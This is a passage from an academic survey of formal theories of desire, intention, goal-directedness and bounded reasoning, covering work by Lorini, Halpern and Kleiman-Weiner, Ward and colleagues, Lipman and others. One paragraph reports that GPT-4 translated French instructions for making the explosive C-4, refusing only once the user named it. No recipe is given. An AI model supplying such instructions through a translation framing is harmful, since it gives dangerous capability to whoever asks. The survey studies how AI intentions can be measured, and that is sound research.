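In *Topic-sensitive intentional modals without topic algebras*, Kroon (2025) takes the opposite approach to Khaitovich and Özgün, arguing that Berto's basic models do not need a separate structure of topics because one can derive topics from the space of possible worlds. The simpler models keep the main valid principles but lose some of the flexibility that Khaitovich and Özgün rely on to separate sentences that are true at the same worlds.

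Even with a separate structure of topics, a theory cannot distinguish some equivalent sentences. Bjerring and Skipper point out that a sentence has the same topic as any equivalent built from the same basic sentences, however long. On such a theory, an agent who believes one must believe the other, even if she cannot recognise the equivalence. A defender could say that she does not understand the longer sentence, but Bjerring and Skipper answer that she may know well what "and" and "not" mean. They also doubt that it is enough to add that her knowledge is split into separate compartments.

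The objection is less damaging for goals. A patient who wants her tooth filled may be unable to recognise that a very long sentence is equivalent to "my tooth is filled", but counting that sentence as her goal adds nothing to what she wants.

They also object that an agent may not recognise when two sentences have the same topic. For Berto, "Cicero was a great orator" and "Tully was a great orator" have the same topic because both names refer to one man, but someone who does not know this may believe the first without believing the second. Bjerring and Skipper suggest making topics relative to the agent's information, which Berto seems reluctant to do.

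O'Neal (2026) questions whether sentences that are true or false are the right objects of intention. In a conference talk abstract, she argues that settling a practical question puts an agent in a state whose content resembles a command, such as "Get the tooth filled!" Beddor and Goldstein had anticipated a milder objection, that people intend actions, and replied that "she intends φ" can be read as "she intends to bring about φ". O'Neal's view would require a different truth condition and would still need a rule for which commands follow from which.

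### Desire as the absence of worst cases

Beddor and Goldstein argue that desire and intention differ in what they entail. Nicholas wants a free trip on a private jet but would hate to pay for one, so it seems false that he wants a trip on a private jet. But if he intends to take a free trip, he also intends to take a trip.

Lorini (2021), in *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*, defines desire in a way that fits Nicholas. An agent ranks the states she envisages, meaning those her knowledge leaves open, by how desirable they are. Then:

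The agent desires φ if and only if φ is false at every state that is minimally desirable for her.

In Lorini's account, an agent who desires φ finds every φ-state at least somewhat attractive. For Nicholas, the worst states are trips he pays for. These are trips but not free trips, so he can desire a free trip without desiring a trip.

Suppose the dental patient ranks a painless filling (world 2) highest, then a painful filling (world 1), then no treatment and no pain (world 4), and finally untreated pain (world 3). Only world 3 is minimally desirable. The table also includes Lorini's strong desire, which requires every state where φ is true to be better than every state where φ is false.

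| Sentence | True at worlds | Does she desire it? | Does she strongly desire it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1, 2 | Yes | Yes |
| p | 1, 3 | No | No |
| f∧p | 1 | Yes | No |
| f∨p | 1, 2, 3 | No | No |
| ¬f∧¬p | 4 | Yes | No |
| f∨¬f | 1, 2, 3, 4 | No | Trivially |

Desire passes from f to the stronger sentence f∧p, because adding a condition can only remove states, but not to the weaker sentence f∨p, which includes the worst state. A normal operator does the reverse. This also explains why the patient desires both a painful filling and the combination of no treatment and no pain, since each is better than the worst state she can envisage.

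If the patient envisages a disaster after the filling and ranks it among the worst states, she does not desire the filling, so the inference to stronger sentences does not make her desire a filling followed by a disaster. Losing the desire for the filling is a drawback, which Casali and colleagues' graded desires share. Lorini compares this notion of desire to the reading of "permitted" on which every way of doing the permitted thing is acceptable.

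When there is at least one worst state, desiring φ is equivalent to a pessimistic preference for φ, which compares the worst φ-state with the worst state where φ is false. In that case, the agent never desires a tautology and never desires both a sentence and its negation. If the states get worse without end, no state is minimally desirable, and the agent desires everything.

Strong desire blocks the inference to f∧p, but it has trouble with several independent aims, as does the simple definition that Doyle and colleagues rejected. The patient cannot strongly desire both the filling and being home by six if she envisages getting either one without the other. Lorini's example of two vehicles at a crossroads avoids this problem. Each vehicle strongly desires not to collide and not to lose time, and they know that a collision would delay them both. No state therefore has a collision without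 a delay, so the two desires do not conflict.

If the patient knows that fillings hurt and that her tooth will not hurt otherwise, she envisages only worlds 1 and 4. World 4 is the worse of the two, so under both definitions she desires pain, even strongly. If she only believes these things, she still envisages all four worlds and does not desire pain.

### Computing attitudes from stored sentences

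Lorini's ranking is part of the model, so someone has to supply it for every state. De Lima, Lorini and colleagues, in *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes* (2025), compute the relevant relations from stored sentences instead. A state consists of a belief base for each agent and a record of which basic sentences are true. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if it is in her base. Everything else follows from three rules:

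- She considers a state possible if every sentence in her base is true there.
- She finds a state attractive if it makes true some α for which her base contains "α→good", where "good" means that she gets a reward.
- She finds a state repulsive if it makes true some α for which her base contains "α→bad", where "bad" means that she gets a punishment.

She is completely attracted to φ if every φ-state in the model is attractive, and completely repelled by φ if every φ-state is repulsive. These two attitudes combine to give four positions. Suppose the patient's base contains f→good, p→bad and f→p, and the model includes states of all four kinds.

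| Sentence | Completely attracted? | Completely repelled? | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | Yes | No | Motivated |
| p | No | Yes | Demotivated |
| f∧p | Yes | Yes | Ambivalent |
| f∨p | No | No | Indifferent |

These results are sensible, and the third improves on Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi's definition, which made "filled and in pain" fully desirable. Here the patient has mixed feelings about it.

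De Lima and colleagues also define realistic versions, which cover only states the agent considers possible. This excludes painless fillings, so the patient is ambivalent about the filling itself. If her base also contains the statement that an untreated tooth does not hurt, the only pain she considers possible comes with a filling. She is then realistically attracted to pain as well as repelled by it.

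Only the belief base is explicit, and no closure rule applies to it. It may contain f→good without containing (f∧f)→good. The derived attitudes are still closed. An agent implicitly believes every consequence of her implicit beliefs, as in Levesque's logic, and if a sentence is attractive to her, so are all stronger sentences and all equivalents. A contradiction is both attractive and repulsive, because there are no states where it is true. In the realistic versions, so is anything the agent believes to be false. De Lima and colleagues explain that an agent has no realistic concern about what she believes is false, but it is odd to call her ambivalent about it.

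With belief bases, a program can check an agent's attitudes without constructing the whole possible-worlds model. According to de Lima and colleagues, an ordinary model of a card game with four players, each holding five of 50 cards, needs about 5.5 × 10²³ states, too many for a program to list. Their program instead uses the belief bases to translate the question of whether an agent has an attitude into a logical formula with quantifiers, which a solver can evaluate. The memory needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, although the time may grow much faster. They published the code and demonstrated it on a concrete example, which they timed.

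Storing desires as beliefs about reward is more controversial. David Lewis argued against reducing desires to beliefs, and critics object that the reduction prevents the two from changing independently. A patient who stopped believing f→good would thereby lose her desire for the filling. De Lima and colleagues reply that they chose the reduction to keep the number of basic notions small, and could have stored desires separately. They also cite a result by Richard Bradley and Christian List that beliefs and desires can stay independent if evaluative sentences are suitably separated from the others, but leave finding such conditions for their own framework to later work.

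## Intended outcomes and limited reasoning in utility models, up to 2026

De Lima and colleagues' belief bases record what attracts and repels an agent, but neither they nor utility functions specify what the agent is trying to achieve by a particular choice. The utilities of a painful filling (6) and of staying at home without pain (2) explain why the dental patient goes to the dentist, but they don't show whether she goes for the filling or for the pain. Expected-utility theory also does not model an agent that cannot work out what its options are worth.

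### Guaranteeing an outcome

Someone who acts to bring about an outcome may lose her reason to act if that outcome is certain to happen anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn this idea into a definition of intention. They use causal models, in which equations give the value of each variable in terms of its causes. To guarantee an outcome, they replace the equation for its variable with a fixed value, which can change the variable's effects but not its causes.

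For an agent that performs an action a, the definition amounts to this:

An agent that performs action a intends to affect a variable if and only if the variable belongs to some set Y that meets two conditions. First, if every variable in Y were guaranteed the value that a would give it, some alternative action would have at least as much expected utility as a. Second, no smaller subset of Y meets the first condition.

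The patient's only alternative to going is to stay at home. Suppose that the visit causes both the filling and the pain.

| What is guaranteed | What she gets by staying at home | Utility | As good as going (6)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Neither | 2 | No |
| The filling | A filling without pain | 10 | Yes |
| Pain | Pain without a filling | 0 | No |
| Both | A filling with pain | 6 | Yes |

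She therefore intends the filling but not the pain. The set in the last row includes pain, but condition 2 excludes that set because the filling alone was enough. The result is the same if the filling itself causes the pain. A guaranteed filling would then hurt at home too, so staying would be worth 6, which is still as good as going.

The definition needs sets because an agent may have several reasons for an action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe Louis, who plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella. If either were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill the other. He would lose his reason to plant it only if both were going to die anyway, so he intends both deaths.

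In the patient's case, the filling and the pain always occur together, so minimal models and Konolige and Pollack's scenarios could not separate them. The test can, because guaranteeing one outcome overrides the equation that links it to the other. Like the ceteris paribus definition of goals, the test needs utilities for a painless filling and for pain without a filling, neither of which is possible for the patient. Its advantage over that definition is that the causal equations determine what else changes when one outcome is fixed.

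The equations also distinguish means from side effects. The patient intends the appointment because, if it were guaranteed, she could skip the tedious phone call and still get the same filling. Terror Bomber intends the children's deaths because they would be enough to bring about the surrender, while Strategic Bomber does not intend them because they would not destroy the factory.

### Cases where the test misfires

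Condition 2 can exclude an outcome that the agent is aiming for. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit to Sander Beckers, a student studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. The grades and the job have a utility of 10 each, and studying has a utility of -1, so she gets 19 in total if she studies. If the job were guaranteed, she would get only 10 without studying, so she would still study. If good grades were guaranteed, she would also get the job, for a total of 20 without studying, so she would not study. Under the definition, she therefore intends to get the grades but not the job.

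Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner respond by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring. If the 10 points are assigned to this feeling, the feeling and the job together form a minimal set, and the student intends the job after all. This repairs the example by changing only how the modeller describes the student.

The test can also count an unwelcome side effect as intended if it would be useful to someone who did not act. Suppose the patient's tooth aches, and the dentist's injection will leave it permanently numb. With a filling, numbness is a nuisance that lowers her utility from 8 to 6. Without a filling, it stops the ache and raises her utility from 2 to 7. She goes to the dentist because this gives her a utility of 6 instead of 2. If numbness were guaranteed, staying at home would be worth 7, so by the definition she intends to be numb, even though she would prefer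 to have the filling without the injection. The test gives this result because it uses the value numbness would have at home instead of its value to her at the dentist's.

She also intends the filling, since a guaranteed filling without numbness is worth 8. But she does not intend the two together, because each is enough by itself, so the pair is not minimal. The combining principle therefore fails for this definition. Splitting always works, because every member of an intended set also counts as intended.

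Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on which alternatives one considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Daniel, a philanthropist who values each school and each clinic he supports at 1. Programme 1 supports five schools and four clinics, programme 2 supports two schools and five clinics, and each costs him 1 to run. He chooses programme 1, which is worth 8. If five schools were guaranteed whatever he chose, programme 2 would be worth 9 and he would switch to it. The schools alone therefore explain his choice, and he does not intend to support the clinics. If the only alternative is to do nothing, he would still choose programme 1 if just the schools or just the clinics were guaranteed, so he intends to support both.

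Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the modeller choose a reference set of alternatives, such as the default action or what society expects. This is a reasonable account of how people talk, since "why did he support programme 1?" may mean "rather than programme 2" or "rather than nothing". But it makes an agent's intention depend on a comparison the agent may never have made.

The choice of variables matters most in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's trolley example. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent diverts it onto a loop of track, where a collision with a man stops it. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the agent intends the collision but not the death, because a guaranteed death would not by itself stop the trolley. If a single variable covers both, the agent intends the death. They accept that intention depends on the model,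 and suggest using the single variable for an agent who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

### From variables to outcomes

A doctor who operates on a patient with cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the death that may result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a definition for particular outcomes, which they treat as values of variables. An agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to affect the variable, considers the outcome possible, and expects at least as much utility from it as from any other possible value of that variable.

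Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that the best possible outcome may be one the agent cannot influence. In their example, a recommender program chooses videos to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the program but does not depend on its choice. By the earlier definition, the program intends only for the user to fall asleep, and does not intend the watching that its choices cause.

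Ward and colleagues apply the guarantee to outcomes in particular settings, where a setting fixes everything that chance determines. An agent intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if the two belong to a set of outcomes and a set of settings for which the guarantee would make an alternative at least as good as the agent's actual choice, and no smaller choice of outcomes or settings would be enough. If the user is going to fall asleep anyway, a guarantee in that setting adds nothing, so the program does not intend the outcome there.

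The definition handles the case of Khaitovich and Özgün's patient, whose treatment reduces his chance of losing his teeth from 100 per cent to 50. He intentionally saves his teeth in the settings where treatment works, but he does not intentionally lose them in the others, because he would have lost them anyway. This result follows from what his choice changes, so there is no need to determine which chances he controls.

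Ward and colleagues also claim, as a corollary, that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would have come about whatever it did. This fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose the patient's brother will drive her to the dentist that evening if she stays at home. A filling gives her a utility of 10, and being driven by her brother lowers her utility by 1. She therefore goes by herself, for a utility of 10 instead of 9, and intentionally causes a filling she would have had anyway.

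- With the filling guaranteed, staying at home is still worth 9, because her brother still comes.
- With her brother's absence guaranteed, staying at home is worth 0, because she gets no filling.
- With both guaranteed, staying at home is worth 10.

Only the pair is enough, so by the definition she intentionally causes both, including a filling she would have had anyway. This seems an acceptable description of her, but it contradicts the corollary. The proof uses a definition of causation that allows other variables to be held fixed, but does not account for that possibility.

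The definition covers what lawyers call direct intent. Ward and colleagues contrast this with indirect intent, which also includes the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. If indirect intent counted, the patient would intend her pain and Strategic Bomber would intend the deaths. A court and a designer of planning programs may therefore need different definitions.

### Compound sentences

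Causal models use variables where earlier theories used sentences, but one can represent a compound sentence with a variable computed from the others. An example is "the tooth is filled or the patient feels pain". The patient's utility depends on the filling and on the pain but not on this extra variable, so guaranteeing the disjunction does not make staying at home any better. She therefore does not intend the disjunction, and weakening fails. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility.

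By the same argument, she does not intend any tautology, or even "filled and filled". The result for "filled and filled" depends on how the modeller set up the model. The modeller could equally have made her utility depend on "filled and filled" and computed "filled" from it, which would have changed her intentions but not her preferences.

### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Applying the test requires knowing the agent's utilities and its beliefs about causes. Ward and colleagues offer a version for observers who know neither, in which the observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that this version agrees with the definition for an agent that acts optimally under every such intervention and changes its policy only to gain utility. Guaranteeing the outcome doesn't change the value of the chosen action, which would have produced that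 outcome anyway, so an optimal agent switches only if an alternative has become at least as good.

Ward and colleagues apply the test to programs trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player crosses a level to collect a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of it, it ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. Collecting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another program, which had trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level once it had a coin in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that this program intended to get the coin.

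They also tested the language model GPT-4. When instructed to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. By the behavioural test, this oddly implied that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives.

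Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the added sentence may have changed the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Either way, the sentence gave GPT-4 new information as well as guaranteeing an outcome. In a causal model, one can fix a variable and leave everything else alone, but in a conversation the user can only guarantee something by mentioning it.

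*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), a general discussion of agency, cites the work alongside the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how far an agent's behaviour as a whole looks like the pursuit of a goal. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right. The measure works as follows:

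1. Choose a utility function to test, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each level of expected utility the mouse could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This gives a range of models, from a clumsy cheese-seeker to a perfect one.
3. Pick the model that best predicts what the mouse does.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's moves, and subtract the same average for random guessing.

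For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the average is −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves. The score is zero for random behaviour and for any utility function whose value the agent cannot affect. Tautologies and inevitable facts therefore score zero as goals, which removes the transference problem.

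The measure has more trouble with side effects. Suppose observers see the dental patient go to the dentist every time, and every visit brings both a filling and pain. A utility function that rewards fillings predicts her behaviour perfectly, and so does one that rewards pain, so both score 0.69. As with the two feasible outcomes in the utility table, observers cannot tell from her behaviour which outcome she is pursuing, because the two always occur together.

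Now suppose that the dentist has anaesthetic on half the days, and the patient knows which. She still goes every time, and her tooth does not hurt if she stays at home. The reward for fillings still scores 0.69. The reward for pain predicts her visits on days without anaesthetic but is no better than guessing on the others, so its score drops to 0.35. Even the lower score is little evidence of whether she likes pain, because MacDermott and colleagues give the same score to an agent that does as badly as possible by a utility function as to one that does as well as possible. Punishing pain therefore scores 0.35 too. They note that giving a negative score to agents that do worse than random would fix this. The punishment would then score below zero, while the reward for pain would stay at 0.35.

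One of their experiments tested the effect of weakening a goal. In a small grid with a cliff along one edge, they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four and scored an agent that behaved optimally for each target. The score for the true target fell as the target grew, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. But when they searched over many utility functions, the best score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and so behaved as if only those were its goal. The measure thus resists weakening a goal to a disjunction, but it sometimes attributes a narrower goal than the agent has.

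MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends heavily on which variables one measures. Any agent that behaves predictably is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would be pointless. They recommend reading the score as how much evidence the chosen variables provide about an agent's goal-directedness.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) disputes that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. Some of its counterexamples are weak. In one, a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, where wandering is as good a strategy as any. In another, the mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. Every move has the same utility in both cases, so the goal-directedness score is zero. The paper objects that zero is also the highest possible score there, which makes every behaviour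 equally goal-directed. This misreads the score, which measures evidence of goal-directedness, because a maze without cheese gives an observer no such evidence.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is much stronger. If a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal may be that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They ask how to distinguish a goal described by a set of propositions from one that adds a proposition to the set, or replaces a proposition with something it entails. Behaviour in a single maze cannot settle this, for the same reason that behaviour in one situation could not separate the filling from the pain. New situations can rule out some of the candidates, as the anaesthetic did, but there are always more candidates than situations.

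They also object that the measure treats the rest of the world as fixed. Two mice competing for one piece of cheese each have to guess what the other will do, and the amount of calculation then grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They discuss a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues for agents that lack the skill to reach a goal. It estimates an agent's capabilities separately and compares its behaviour with the best it could do. This helps to distinguish a clumsy mouse from an indifferent one, but does not make the goal itself more precise.

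### Savage's bet on a digit of π

All these tests compare expected utilities, so they assume the agent can work out what each option would bring. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), the statistician Leonard Savage questioned this assumption. He considered a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if doing so cost more than the prize.

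Suppose a ticket costs $1 and pays $10 if the ten-thousandth digit of π is 7. In expected-utility theory, an option assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world, and the agent averages over the states. But the digit is the same in every consistent state, so the ticket either gains $9 in all of them or loses $1 in all of them. Someone who doesn't know the digit might reasonably give 7 a one-in-ten chance and expect to break even, but no assignment of probabilities to consistent states can represent this person.

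The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that the problem applies to logical consequence in general, not just to π. Savage wondered whether one could improve the theory to allow for the effort of thinking, but he suspected that this would lead to paradox.

### Lipman's impossible states

Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, traces logical omniscience to the requirement that states be consistent. Lipman sees three difficulties with the obvious remedy of adding inconsistent states, as logicians did with impossible worlds. The agent would have to rank a vastly larger set of options. The theorist would have to justify including very strange states, such as one where 200 times 1 is not 200. The theorist would also need to know what the agent prefers after learning nonsense, for example that envelope a holds $10 more than b, b holds $10 more than c, and c holds $10 more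 than a.

Lipman avoids these difficulties by deriving the impossible states from the agent's choices. Suppose a dental patient has £160 to spend. Told that a filling costs £156, she accepts. Told that it costs £12 × 13, she declines, because she is afraid it may be more than she has. The two statements are logically equivalent, so ordinary expected utility cannot represent her. The construction then goes as follows:

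1. Record what she prefers after each consistent set of information she might receive.
2. Find the equivalent sets of information to which she responds differently.
3. Add states in which one is true and the other is not. In this case, the fee is £12 × 13 in the new state, but it is not £156.
4. Choose consequences and probabilities for the new states so that her choices maximise expected utility.

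She rules out the impossible state after hearing "£156" but not after hearing "£12 × 13". In the second case, she declines because she fears overspending in the impossible state.

The third step is possible only under two conditions. Lipman counts one set of information as at least as informative to the agent as another if she treats them as equivalent, or if adding the second to the first makes no difference to her. This relation must be transitive, and a set of information must be at least as informative as several statements together exactly when it is at least as informative as each of them separately. Lipman proves that suitable states exist if and only if both conditions hold. With some mild further assumptions, expected utility can then represent the agent.

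The conditions exclude some ordinary people. A patient may have time to work out the fee from "£12 × 13", or to work out from the fee whether she can afford a taxi home, but not both. Her information relation is then not transitive. Lipman acknowledges that the theory rules out agents who can do only a fixed amount of reasoning, but Savage's worry about the cost of thinking suggests that these are the agents most worth describing.

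Like the impossible worlds in the logics of goals, these states only describe the agent. They can represent a patient who thinks that 12 × 13 may exceed 160, and can just as easily represent one who thinks that 2 × 2 may exceed 160.

### Prices for unproved sentences

Logical induction provides a standard for judging such beliefs. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues presented the theory in *Logical Induction* (2016) and summarised it in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). They treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices on a stock market. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 50 per cent on a certain day, anyone may buy or sell its shares that day for 50 cents.

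The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time, so their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of their task. The reasoner must be computable, so it cannot know every truth of mathematics.

In Savage's example, suppose the reasoner prices "this digit is 7" at 50 cents for each of a series of remote digits of π. About one in ten of the digits observed so far is a 7. A trader who sold a share each time would collect 50 cents and pay out an average of 10, for a profit of 40 cents a share. If the pattern continued, the profits would grow without limit, so the reasoner must lower its prices. It can thus hold sensible beliefs about digits that nobody has yet computed. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors outpace the deductive process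 that supplies them with proofs.

The standard applies only in the long run. It rules out unlimited profits but allows a bad price today, so it offers little reassurance to someone buying a single ticket. *Logical Induction* presents it as a criterion for the beliefs of reasoners with limited powers of deduction, so a theory of what they should do would have to add utilities.

### Options described in a language

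In *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2021), Blume, Easley and Halpern instead change the description of the options, treating each one as a short program. If a and b are options and t is a sentence, then "if t then a else b" is also an option. Savage's ticket becomes "if the ten-thousandth digit of π is 7, then receive $10, else receive nothing". The agent ranks such programs, and the theorist constructs states and outcomes from the ranking.

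Because t is a sentence and not a set of states, the agent can treat two equivalent tests differently. The patient might accept "if the fee is at most £160, then have the filling, else go home" but reject the same plan with £160 written as a sum she cannot work out. Blume, Easley and Halpern explain such framing effects by supposing that the two tests are not equivalent in the agent's theory of the world, which differs from the modeller's.

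This flexibility does not extend to all calculations. For example, one lottery over prizes a, b and c gives a two-thirds chance of a further draw, with a at 1/4 and b at 3/4, and otherwise gives c. Another gives a with probability 1/6, and otherwise a further draw with b at 3/5 and c at 2/5. Both give a with probability 1/6, b with probability 1/2 and c with probability 1/3. People with limited processing power may not notice that the lotteries are equivalent, but the theory treats them as the same because it interprets options as functions from states to probabilities of outcomes. Blume, Easley and Halpern leave this case to later work.

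### Mistakes in reasoning and the test of intention

A test of intention gives wrong results if it relies on beliefs that the agent has not worked out. Suppose that every raffle ticket with a composite number wins £200. A woman takes ticket 91 because she likes the picture on it, which is worth £1 to her. She is convinced that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. The ticket wins in every logically consistent state, so the model values taking it at £201. In the model, she would still take the ticket if she were going to get either the prize or the picture anyway, but not if she were going to get both. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, she therefore intends to win £200, even though she believes the ticket cannot win.

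Ordinary mistakes do not cause this problem. In an example that goes back to Roderick Chisholm, Louis plans to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Ward and colleagues represent Louis's beliefs by a causal model in which the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he does not intend the pedestrian's death. A modeller could likewise give the woman an equation under which ticket 91 loses. But that equation would add an impossible state by hand, and the definition of intention does not specify which false equations a limited reasoner should have.

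A theory of limited reasoning also doesn't identify which outcome a dental patient intends. Lipman's construction, logical induction and the language of programs can all represent a patient who goes to the dentist for the filling or one who goes for the pain, but the two may have the same beliefs and make the same choice.

Bjorndahl and Halpern's *Language-based Decisions* (2021) comes closest to treating the two problems together. Its basic options have the form "make φ true", and an agent can compare them with doing nothing. For example, a dental patient prefers making "the tooth is filled" true to doing nothing, since even a painful filling is better than staying at home. Whether she prefers making "the patient feels pain" true depends on which situation she regards as the closest one where she is in pain. She prefers doing nothing if that situation is untreated pain, but prefers making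 the sentence true if it is a painful filling. The theory derives closeness from her preferences among options, so it can represent her preference about the pain but not explain it.
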